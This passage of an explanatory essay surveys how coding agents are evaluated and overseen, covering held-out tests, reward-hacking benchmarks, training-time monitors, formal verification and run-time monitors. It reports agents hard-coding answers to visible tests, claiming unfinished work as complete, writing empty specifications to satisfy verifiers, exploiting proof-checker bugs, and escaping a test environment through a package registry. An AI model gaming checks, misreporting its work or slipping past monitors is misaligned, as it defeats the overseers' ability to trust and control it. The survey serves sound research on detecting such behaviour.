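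But 50 bits is only about six characters of text. For programs of up to 1,000 characters, the same calculation requires about 108,000 random tests. A program that passes them all could still fail on nearly 5% of inputs, so the calculation can't establish that a program never fails.

Neural networks seem to be biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible 7-bit inputs, and varied the strength of this bias by changing how widely the initial parameters were spread. Networks with a stronger bias made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs when the intended function was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was complex. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that the language model GPT-3 also assigns higher probability to sequences that a short expression can generate, and that language models have this bias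 even before training.

The tests also have to be well chosen. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the inputs are the sixteen 4-bit numbers and the intended output is the first bit. The correct output for the first eight, 0000 to 0111, is always 0. If the learner sees only those, the simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. Inputs chosen at random would very likely reveal the pattern.

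The simplest program that passes a large random sample of tests can still be wrong. "Divisible by 4" is simpler than the full leap-year rule and correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would pass any test from that period. The faulty TimSort was also simpler than the corrected version, which checks one more length on the stack.

A language model's preferences also come from the code it was trained on. A model trained on thousands of leap-year programs may well favour the full calendar rule, even though it is longer. This helps when the programmers knew the right answer, but a model that learned to sort from the Java code of 2012 would also have learned TimSort's bug.

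## Coding agents measured on tests they could not see

The reward doesn't determine which of the passing programs a model writes, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They usually give an agent, a model that can edit files and run programs by itself, only some of the tests. The agent can run these visible tests any number of times while it works. The researchers run the remaining, held-out tests only on the finished program.

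Different held-out tests catch different faulty programs. In the leap-year example, a test of 2032 would catch only the "2024 or 2028" program, and a test of 2100 would catch only the "divisible by 4" program.

### SpecBench

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 30 pieces of systems software. The researchers' own versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads JSON data, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system.

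Each task comes with a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests. A visible test checks one feature, while a held-out test combines several. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test checks all three in a single query. The agent can read in the specification that users will combine features, and the researchers' own version of each program passes both sets of tests.

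Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap:

```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed
```

The researchers did about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with models from several other companies. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests were much lower and varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its work.

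Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' version (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. But size is a poor guide to any particular run, because the fitted trend accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

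Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The larger programs also had fewer visible tests for their size, which may be another reason for the trend. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines, or roughly ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for about 45,600 lines, or roughly one per thousand. Most of the short tasks required Python and the long ones required C or Go, so harder languages may also have contributed.

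Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models still had one. Strong and weak models had almost the same visible scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores couldn't have told them apart.

### What more searching does

The agents revised their programs many times, and a search procedure chose which version to work on next. Revision did not reliably close the gaps, though it should have if they were only a sign of unfinished work. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on.

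In one run, Codex had to write a compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line program that recognized the visible test inputs and returned stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure ranked versions by their visible score, so it discarded the genuine compiler and kept the later program.

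The SpecBench paper includes an earlier study by the same team, which measured the effect of search on 43 routines for graphics processors. Agents tried to make each routine faster by itself, and the researchers then checked whether the new version also sped up the training of a complete AI model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster routine was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

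The team also asked the agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. When the team did this after every improvement, the share of graphics tasks that improved only on the visible measure fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. Doing the same on a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap shows an agent gaming the visible tests, because a program that really meets the specification would pass both sets. Their own examples suggest that this is too strong:

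| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Codex's earlier, genuine C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| SQL database with unconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The compiler with stored answers is a clear case of reward hacking, but the database isn't. The agent that wrote it produced separate code for each kind of query, and these pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. For example, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately reward hacking here. When they classified the programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures like this one were much more common.

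The database still counts as "reward hacking" if the term means any case in which optimizing the visible score leaves the real aim unmet. But its 65-point gap provides little evidence about whether an agent would knowingly cheat. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes SpecBench's gap, which compares test outcomes, from direct observation of an agent storing answers or changing tests.

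Another experiment in the SpecBench paper helps to separate inability from gaming. The researchers added visible tests that combined features, like the held-out tests. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could connect the features when the visible tests required it. However, that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, and on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. In those cases the agents probably couldn't write a program that handled the combinations, even with visible tests for them.

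An agent can also fail a held-out test because the specification leaves out something the test requires. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a set of 98 programming tasks based on the histories of real projects. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file location that the description didn't give and the agent couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing held-out tests that add no new requirements. Their own programs pass these tests, which shows that the tests can be passed, but not that the specification contains everything an agent needs to pass them.

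The gap also has to be read alongside the held-out score. A compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero because it fails both sets of tests, and the SpecBench results include such cases.

Even a perfect score on both sets of tests doesn't confirm a "never" requirement, because the held-out tests are finite too, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. By the 3/n rule, passing all 93 of a task's held-out tests would support a failure rate below about 3% only if those tests were a random sample of real use, which they aren't.

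Claude's C Compiler shows how a large test suite can miss a whole requirement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under human supervision, and it passed all of the more than 900 widely used C compiler tests that the developers ran. Zhao and colleagues then ran their 299 held-out tests, 61 of which contain invalid C code that a compiler should reject. The compiler failed about 50 of the 299, nearly all of them because it accepted invalid code. No test with a valid program can show that a compiler violates the requirement "never accept an invalid program", so adding thousands more valid programs would not have exposed the fault.

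### What held-out tests catch and miss

SpecBench's held-out tests differ in kind from its visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) instead holds back a random 30% of each problem's existing tests, up to ten. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and is designed to make cheating easy. The agents can read and change the visible tests, and they are not told that other tests exist.

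People then reviewed the suspicious programs and separated reward hacking, such as storing the answers to visible tests, from what the paper calls heuristic solutions. A heuristic solution follows a rule that gives the right output on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, a program might always return 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually correct.

Three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) wrote 435 programs for the 145 problems with clear requirements. According to the paper's percentages, nine of these passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Two of the nine contained stored answers and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test.

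Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every test, including the held-out ones, as one would expect when the held-out tests resemble the visible ones. Such tests catch stored answers, as a test of 2032 would in the leap-year example, but they can't catch a program that fails only on a kind of input missing from the whole collection. No program with stored answers passed all the tests for a clear problem. Two of Claude Code's programs with stored answers failed even some visible tests, so a researcher who examined only programs with a perfect visible score would have overlooked them.

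Gabor and colleagues had more success with language models that read the problem and the finished program and judged whether the program was a real solution. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and raised one false alarm. This evidence is limited because there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a trick that every method missed could have gone unnoticed.

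The remaining nine problems had unclear or faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers. On these, the agents stored answers in 9 of 27 attempts, compared with 4 of 435 on the clear problems. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that these agents stored answers mainly when an honest solution was unlikely to pass.

### Penalizing shortcuts during training

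SpecBench and EvilGenie tested finished models. The Qwen team's June 2026 study, *The Verification Horizon*, examined what a version of Qwen-Turbo learned while it was being trained on software repairs, and tried to prevent reward hacking during that training.

The team added two safeguards to the tests. The first was a language-model judge that examined each task before training and rejected any with an unclear description or tests that didn't match it. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the coding agent never solved, so repeated failure was partly a sign of a bad task.

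The second safeguard was a monitor that checked the record of each attempt, including the commands the model ran and the files it opened. If the record matched a known kind of shortcut, such as looking up the published correction, the monitor reduced the reward. Periodically, another model examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three sets of repair tasks. These are the averages:

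| Share of attempts that | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| passed the tests with a shortcut the monitor recognized | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without it, even though that model's passes included far more shortcuts. Without monitoring, the total pass rate could also stay high late in training while the rate of clean passes dropped sharply.

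The 0.56% figure may undercount shortcuts, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to count them. The model learned to avoid behaviour that the monitor penalizes, but any shortcut missing from the monitor's list counts as a clean pass. Regular updates to the list make missed shortcuts less likely but can't rule them out. An independent review of a sample of clean passes would give better evidence of whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts altogether.

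One of the three sets was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had stopped using by then. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the tests were flawed and that benchmark material had leaked into models' training data. Such leakage can make a held-out test useless even if the agent never sees the test while working. But the monitor had a similar effect on the other two sets, where recognized shortcuts fell from 23.76% to 0.84% and from 20.61% to 0.13%.

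### Overfitting that went with failure

The Qwen team also reported that attempts that overfitted to visible tests succeeded less often than average, which doesn't fit the usual picture of reward hacking. In 30% of attempts on the training tasks, the model fitted its changes to the visible tests instead of the problem. These attempts succeeded 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, which implies a rate of about 63.6% for attempts without overfitting. The model looked up an existing solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those succeeded.

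One explanation is that the model overfitted mostly when it was stuck. Suppose honest attempts pass 80% of the time on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and the model overfits only on hard tasks, which raises its pass rate there to 50%. Overfitted attempts would then pass less often than average, even though overfitting improved the model's chances. EvilGenie's results on unclear problems fit this explanation, but the Qwen team's figures combine all tasks, so they can't confirm it.

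The explanation matters for training because many methods compare attempts at the same task. If overfitting helps on hard tasks, these methods will reinforce it there, whatever its average effect across all tasks. If it instead lowers the chance of success on each task, training should gradually make it rarer, even without a monitor.

### Newer models

SpecBench's results are for models from early 2026 or before, and no one seems to have published its gap for models released since the middle of the year. The closest newer measurement is *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026). It covers 69 long tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. Many steps come with public checks, but the tests that decide whether the agent passes are mostly hidden.

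Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine models. It passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 17.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol each had 10.1%. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model in any attempt.

Zeng and colleagues compare the hidden test results with the agents' own reports, not with visible test scores. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no problem, the step had failed 57% of the time. The rate was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7. These percentages aren't comparable with SpecBench's gaps, because a single failed check fails the whole step.

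The agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but got the sizes of certain elements wrong. Two public tests and 22 hidden tests covered these elements. An agent's own tests don't solve this problem, because if it has misread the specification, its tests will contain the same mistake. In the successful attempts, agents more often compared their results with an independent source, such as an existing program known to work.

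*AgentSWE* (October 2026) found large gaps between visible and held-out scores in a different kind of task, in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents. One program by DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the held-out ones. In tasks that asked for improvements to an existing agent, the average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on held-out ones, although both sets of cases came from the same collection. SpecBench also included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its AgentSWE result is newer evidence about the same model.

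*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of repair tasks in which the tests contradicted the description. An agent can pass such tests only by departing from the description, so the result shows what the model does when honest work can't succeed, not how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating should reduce the number of stored answers, but it wouldn't by itself fix a database whose features don't work together.

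### No separate scores for safety and liveness

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained or prompted coding agents with visible tests and then scored their programs separately on safety and liveness requirements. It is therefore unknown whether agents that work towards passing tests neglect liveness requirements (something must eventually happen) more than safety requirements (something must never happen).

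SpecBench's tasks include a web server, a network protocol and an operating-system core, all of which should keep running. A held-out test of such a program can check whether something happens by a deadline, but not whether it eventually happens. To score liveness, researchers would need another method, such as searching for repeated states.

*CONCUR* (2026) uses model checking to evaluate concurrent programs written by 23 language models, because faulty concurrent programs may pass ordinary tests. SpecGuard excludes concurrency and requirements that concern only termination.

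Some studies score safety and liveness separately, but on other tasks. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asks models separately whether an existing program terminates and whether it can reach an error. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to prove that given system designs meet their requirements, with ten tasks of each type. In one version of the tasks, the models succeeded in 76 of 110 attempts at safety tasks and 58 of 110 attempts at liveness tasks, although the two types were almost equally long. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved every task of both types, so the difference came from the other nine.

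## Proofs and run-time monitors in place of tests

Held-out tests catch some faults that visible tests miss, but they are also finite. Developers can instead prove that a program meets its requirement before anyone runs it, or attach a monitor that checks the program while it runs and intervenes when necessary.

### A ten-line program with its proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write the requirement and some hints for the proof next to the code, and the verifier checks that the code meets the requirement on every input. This program divides a by d through repeated subtraction:

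```
1   method Divide(a: nat, d: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
2     requires d > 0
3     ensures a == q * d + r && r < d
4   {
5     q, r := 0, a;
6     while r >= d
7       invariant a == q * d + r
8       decreases r
9     { q, r := q + 1, r - d; }
10  }
```

A nat is a whole number that isn't negative. Line 2 restricts the inputs, and line 3 requires q and r to be the quotient and the remainder. For 17 divided by 5, q and r start at 0 and 17, then become 1 and 12, 2 and 7, and finally 3 and 2. Lines 7 and 8 are there only for the proof and do nothing when the program runs.

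The invariant in line 7 proves the safety part, that the program never stops with a wrong answer:

- Line 5 makes the invariant true, because a = 0 · d + a.
- Line 9 preserves it, because (q + 1) · d + (r − d) equals q · d + r.
- The loop ends only when r < d, which together with the invariant gives line 3.

This argument doesn't use line 2. If d is 0, the invariant still holds after every pass, but the program subtracts 0 forever. A tester couldn't detect this by finding a repeated state, because q keeps growing.

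Line 8 deals with termination by giving `r` as the ranking function, a quantity that falls at each step and cannot fall for ever. Each pass reduces `r` by `d`, which is at least 1 because of line 2, and `r` can't go below 0. The loop therefore ends after at most `a` passes. Without line 2, Dafny rejects the program because it can no longer show that `r` falls.

A test with 17 and 5 confirms the requirement for those two numbers. The proof uses letters instead of numbers, so the same short calculation covers every pair of inputs and every pass through the loop.

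The hard part is finding a suitable ranking function. The current number doesn't work for the Collatz program because it can rise, as it does on the way from 27 to 4,616, and nobody has found a quantity that provably works.

Ranking functions also help with programs that never stop. Suppose a server answers requests in the order they arrive. For any waiting request, the number of requests ahead of it falls with each answer and never rises, because new requests join the back of the queue. So if the scheduler is fair, every request eventually gets an answer. This proof fails for the earlier server that always answers client 1 first, because each new request from client 1 goes ahead of client 2's.

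### How often models write verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for code with a machine-checked proof that it met the specification. The tasks used Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust). A model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the error messages between attempts.

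At least one model solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to choose the steps. Verus proofs also have to account for machine integers that can overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models do worse in Lean mainly because their Lean training data is mostly mathematics.

Later results vary with the size of the task. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that wrote verified Dafny programs for 28.0% of a set of hard competition problems. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 tasks based on real software projects, each with many functions and interdependent specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.

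VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, has 1,007 competition problems in Rust. When its developers gave GPT-5.5 the code and the specification, the model wrote an acceptable Verus proof on the first attempt for only 13.95% of the problems. Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated all the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

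| Date | Language | Task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Dafny | code and proof, mostly one function | 82% (best single model: 68%) |
| September 2025 | Verus | the same | 44% (31%) |
| September 2025 | Lean | the same | 27% (18%) |
| June 2026 | Dafny | code and proof, hard competition problems | 28% |
| August 2026 | Lean | code and proofs for a whole project | 27 of 43 |
| October 2026 | Lean | proofs for existing code | 1,007 of 1,007 |
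| October 2026 | Verus | proofs for existing code, the 50 longest | 49 of 50 |

The newer model accounts for only part of the jump from 13.95% to 100%. Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions. In the Verus experiment it had ten attempts per problem, and only 18 of the 50 proofs succeeded on the first attempt. It may also have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

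One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program moves digits one at a time from the variable cur to the variable res. Opus 5.5 proved the program correct with the invariant that neither variable is negative and that continuing from the current state leads to the right answer. The proof took three submissions and about two minutes. The official Verus proof uses nearly the same invariant, but the agent had no access to that proof.

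These results mostly concern programs that should stop. Ye and colleagues left out most concurrent and temporal protocols because they were hard to translate into Lean. The comparison of safety and liveness proofs in *TLA-Verus* is still the best evidence for such systems.

### What a reward for proofs leaves open

Developers can also train models with the verifier's verdict as the reward. If the reward is for passing tests, programs that earn it can still differ on untested inputs. A verifier accepts a program only if it meets the specification on all inputs, so accepted programs can differ only where the specification leaves a choice.

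A small omission from a specification can allow a useless program to be proved correct. If line 3 of the division program required only a == q * d + r, the program could skip the loop, set q to 0 and r to a, and stop. With a = 17 and d = 5, the requirement holds because 17 = 0 · 5 + 17. The verifier would be right to accept this program, just as it would accept one that actually divides.

The problem is worse when the model writes the specification too. In Dafny, "ensures true" requires nothing of the output, and "requires false" allows no inputs, so any code satisfies either. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model trained to write Dafny specifications for existing code exploited the reward by writing specifications so weak that the verifier trivially accepted them. The researchers added a reward based on which specifications logically imply others.

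According to *SpecRL* (2026), training drifts this way because an empty specification passes verification, while a meaningful one may fail and score lower. A model that has learned to write empty specifications may need many training steps to rediscover useful ones. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for the two empty forms, for proofs that assume what they need, or for changes to the original code.

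Such rules block only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted program, and the audit can overrule the verifier. It doesn't use the model's reasoning, because earlier work found that models can learn to hide reward hacking there.

A specification can also leave out a requirement that nobody thought to write down. In five attempts at projects in *Vero*, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. The new code was correct but less efficient, and the specifications didn't mention efficiency. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these attempts, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms, but the verified programs would have been too slow for a developer who needed the original speed.

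### How often specifications are too weak

Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the programs that had passed verification. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In these cases, the models had solved the tasks as written but not as the researchers had intended them.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a much larger gap. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model solves programming problems in Dafny and the solutions are then translated into Python. On a standard set of short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line, so Dafny had checked that they stop and don't crash, but not that their answers are right.

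Only 1.9% had an "ensures" line that referred to a separately defined specification. This figure slightly overstates the problem, because a requirement written directly into the line can be just as meaningful. The model was following an example in its instructions that had no "ensures" line, not trying to cheat. Most of the programs were right anyway, as 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests, but the word "verified" gave no information about whether a program was right.

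Vempaty and colleagues also measured their own system, which rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some failures.

In one of the two sets, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests. Their specifications were then checked more directly, including for whether they would reject known wrong answers. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all these checks. For the others, the proof had established less than it should have, even though the tests had found no fault in the program.

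### Four conditions on a proof of safety

A proof can also mislead for reasons outside the specification. Kang and Kim give four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees that a deployed system is safe:

1. The proof checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind it is consistent.
3. The definitions express what people mean by safety.
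4. The deployed system can do nothing that the mathematical model of it can't.

The first condition has failed recently. Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, to check every proof. In 2026, version 4.32.1 fixed a soundness fault in the kernel that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI reported after having AI systems attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to write two proofs of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone with such a proof could have "proved" that any program is safe. Checking a proof with several independently written programs, as Lean's community did with the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, makes such a fault less likely to go unnoticed. Systems that grade proofs automatically have failed too. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes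 one that gave full marks to an invalid proof.

The second condition affects safety and liveness differently. Suppose a theory proved that a program never misbehaves, but the program did misbehave on some run. The theory could also prove that this run contains a violation, because the run can be checked step by step, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove a false safety claim.

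A consistent theory can, however, prove that a program stops when it actually runs forever. Suppose T is a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding the false axiom that T contains a contradiction produces another consistent theory. This new theory proves that a program searching T for a contradiction will eventually stop, but the program never does. A proof of termination is therefore reliable only if the theory's relevant theorems are true, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

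Gödel's theorem also prevents such a theory from proving its own consistency. But mathematicians have studied the standard theories for about a century, and every proof in a theory relies on the same assumption that the theory is consistent. Kang and Kim consider this better than making a new unproved claim for each program.

People check the third and fourth conditions by reading and testing. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications by running them on correct answers and on deliberately altered ones, and AI agents reviewed the rest. They also ran some of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs matched those of the Rust originals. A finite set of tests therefore supports the claim that the theorems are about the right programs, even though the proofs cover every input.

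The fourth condition failed in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. The environment included a package registry, from which the agents could download software. The people who validated the environment treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

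### A monitor that halts the program

A monitor can enforce a requirement without a proof about the program it watches. In 2000, Schneider studied monitors that halt a program when it is about to break a rule. Cassar (2018) explains in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Take the rule "never send data after reading the secret file". A monitor for it needs two states:

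| Monitor's state | Program reads the secret file | Program sends data | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| not read | change to "read" | allow | allow |
| read | allow | halt the program | allow |

Suppose the program sends a message, reads the secret file, does a calculation and tries to send another message. The monitor allows the first three actions, changes state when the program reads the file, and halts the program before it sends the second message. It doesn't need to store the rest of the run or use any information about the code.

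Halting works only for safety properties, which follows from the definitions. Suppose a monitor halts every run that would violate a property P and no others.

1. Take any run that would violate P. The monitor halts it after some finite prefix.
2. The monitor has seen only this prefix and the action that the program is about to take, so it would halt every run that begins in the same way.
3. It never halts a run that satisfies P, so no run that begins this way satisfies P.
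4. Every violation of P therefore has a bad prefix, which makes P a safety property.

For "every request eventually gets an answer", there is never a reason for the monitor to halt the program, because a late answer is always possible. Halting would also prevent any late answer. If a monitor stopped the repaired lock because process B had waited too long, B would never print.

Run-time monitors can't enforce even all safety properties. "A prints a page within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, but halting the program at step 999 doesn't make A print. Monitoring works when the bad thing is an action that the monitor can block, not when it is a failure to act.

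The secret-file rule is also only a substitute for what its author probably wants, which is that the secret doesn't leak. Checking that requires comparing several runs, as in the sign-up program example, and a monitor observes only one. The rule therefore blocks even a harmless weather report sent after the file has been read. It can also miss a leak if another file contains a copy of the secret.

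### Monitors that change what a program does

Jay Ligatti and colleagues later studied monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions or insert actions of their own. By Cassar's standards, such a monitor is sound if the resulting run always satisfies the requirement, and transparent if it leaves acceptable runs unchanged or replaces them with equivalent ones.

For the secret file, such a monitor could drop the forbidden message and let the program continue. It can also enforce some liveness properties. Suppose a shop's program must never hand over a ticket without eventually receiving payment. A halting monitor can't distinguish a late payment from one that will never arrive. An edit automaton can hold the ticket back and release it once the payment arrives. If the payment never arrives, the customer never gets the ticket, so the requirement still holds.

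This works because an acceptable run keeps returning to moments when nothing is pending. A busy server may never reach such a moment. If each new request arrives just before the previous one is answered, every request gets an answer, but at least one is always pending. A monitor that held back actions until nothing was pending would never release them.

A monitor could instead insert the missing answers, but only if it can produce them. It can send "try again later" to a waiting client, which formally satisfies "every request gets an answer", but it can't supply the result of a calculation the server never finished. Holding actions back also takes memory, and Cassar cites work showing that some properties enforceable in theory would need an impractical amount.

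### A run-time contract for AI agents

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose making monitors of this kind central to the safety of AI agents. They argue that training can make a model more likely to behave well but can't guarantee it, so the software that connects the model to files, networks and other tools (the harness) should enforce the rules.

One half of the contract prevents harmful actions. For example, the harness might let a coding agent read files and run tests, but require a person's approval before it deletes files or publishes code. Ng and colleagues model each layer of these restrictions as a finite automaton that enforces one safety property. Several automata can run together without interfering if they watch different kinds of action.

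The other half concerns evidence. The harness accepts a task as finished only if its own record contains specified proof, such as a repeated run of the test suite or a successful lookup of each citation. This is also a safety property, because it requires that the harness never accept work before the evidence exists. This check catches an agent that falsely reports success, but it doesn't make the agent finish. If the evidence is a passing test suite, it has all the limits of that suite. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that an agent can stay within every boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success.

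To support the proposal, Ng and colleagues examined 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. The remaining one was mainly a problem with the system's goals. Hindsight makes it easy to see which rule would have helped, and the researchers present these judgments as a recurring pattern, not as proof about each case. Only two of the 12 agent systems they reviewed documented a requirement for evidence before accepting work.

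One objection is that a sufficiently capable system might get around external limits, so its goals matter more than the limits. Ng and colleagues reply that such a system could also deceive the people who evaluate its goals, so developers would still need checks at run time.

Kang and Kim raise the more basic difficulty that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. If a program can reach the outside world in only a few ways, someone can list them and check that the monitor covers each one. Otherwise, "no path avoids the monitor" is itself a "never" claim that tests can't confirm. Relying on a monitor can still be worthwhile, because a monitor with two states is far easier to prove correct than an AI agent. But in July 2026 the agents got out through the package registry, which no monitor covered, so even a proof that the monitor was correct would not have stopped them.
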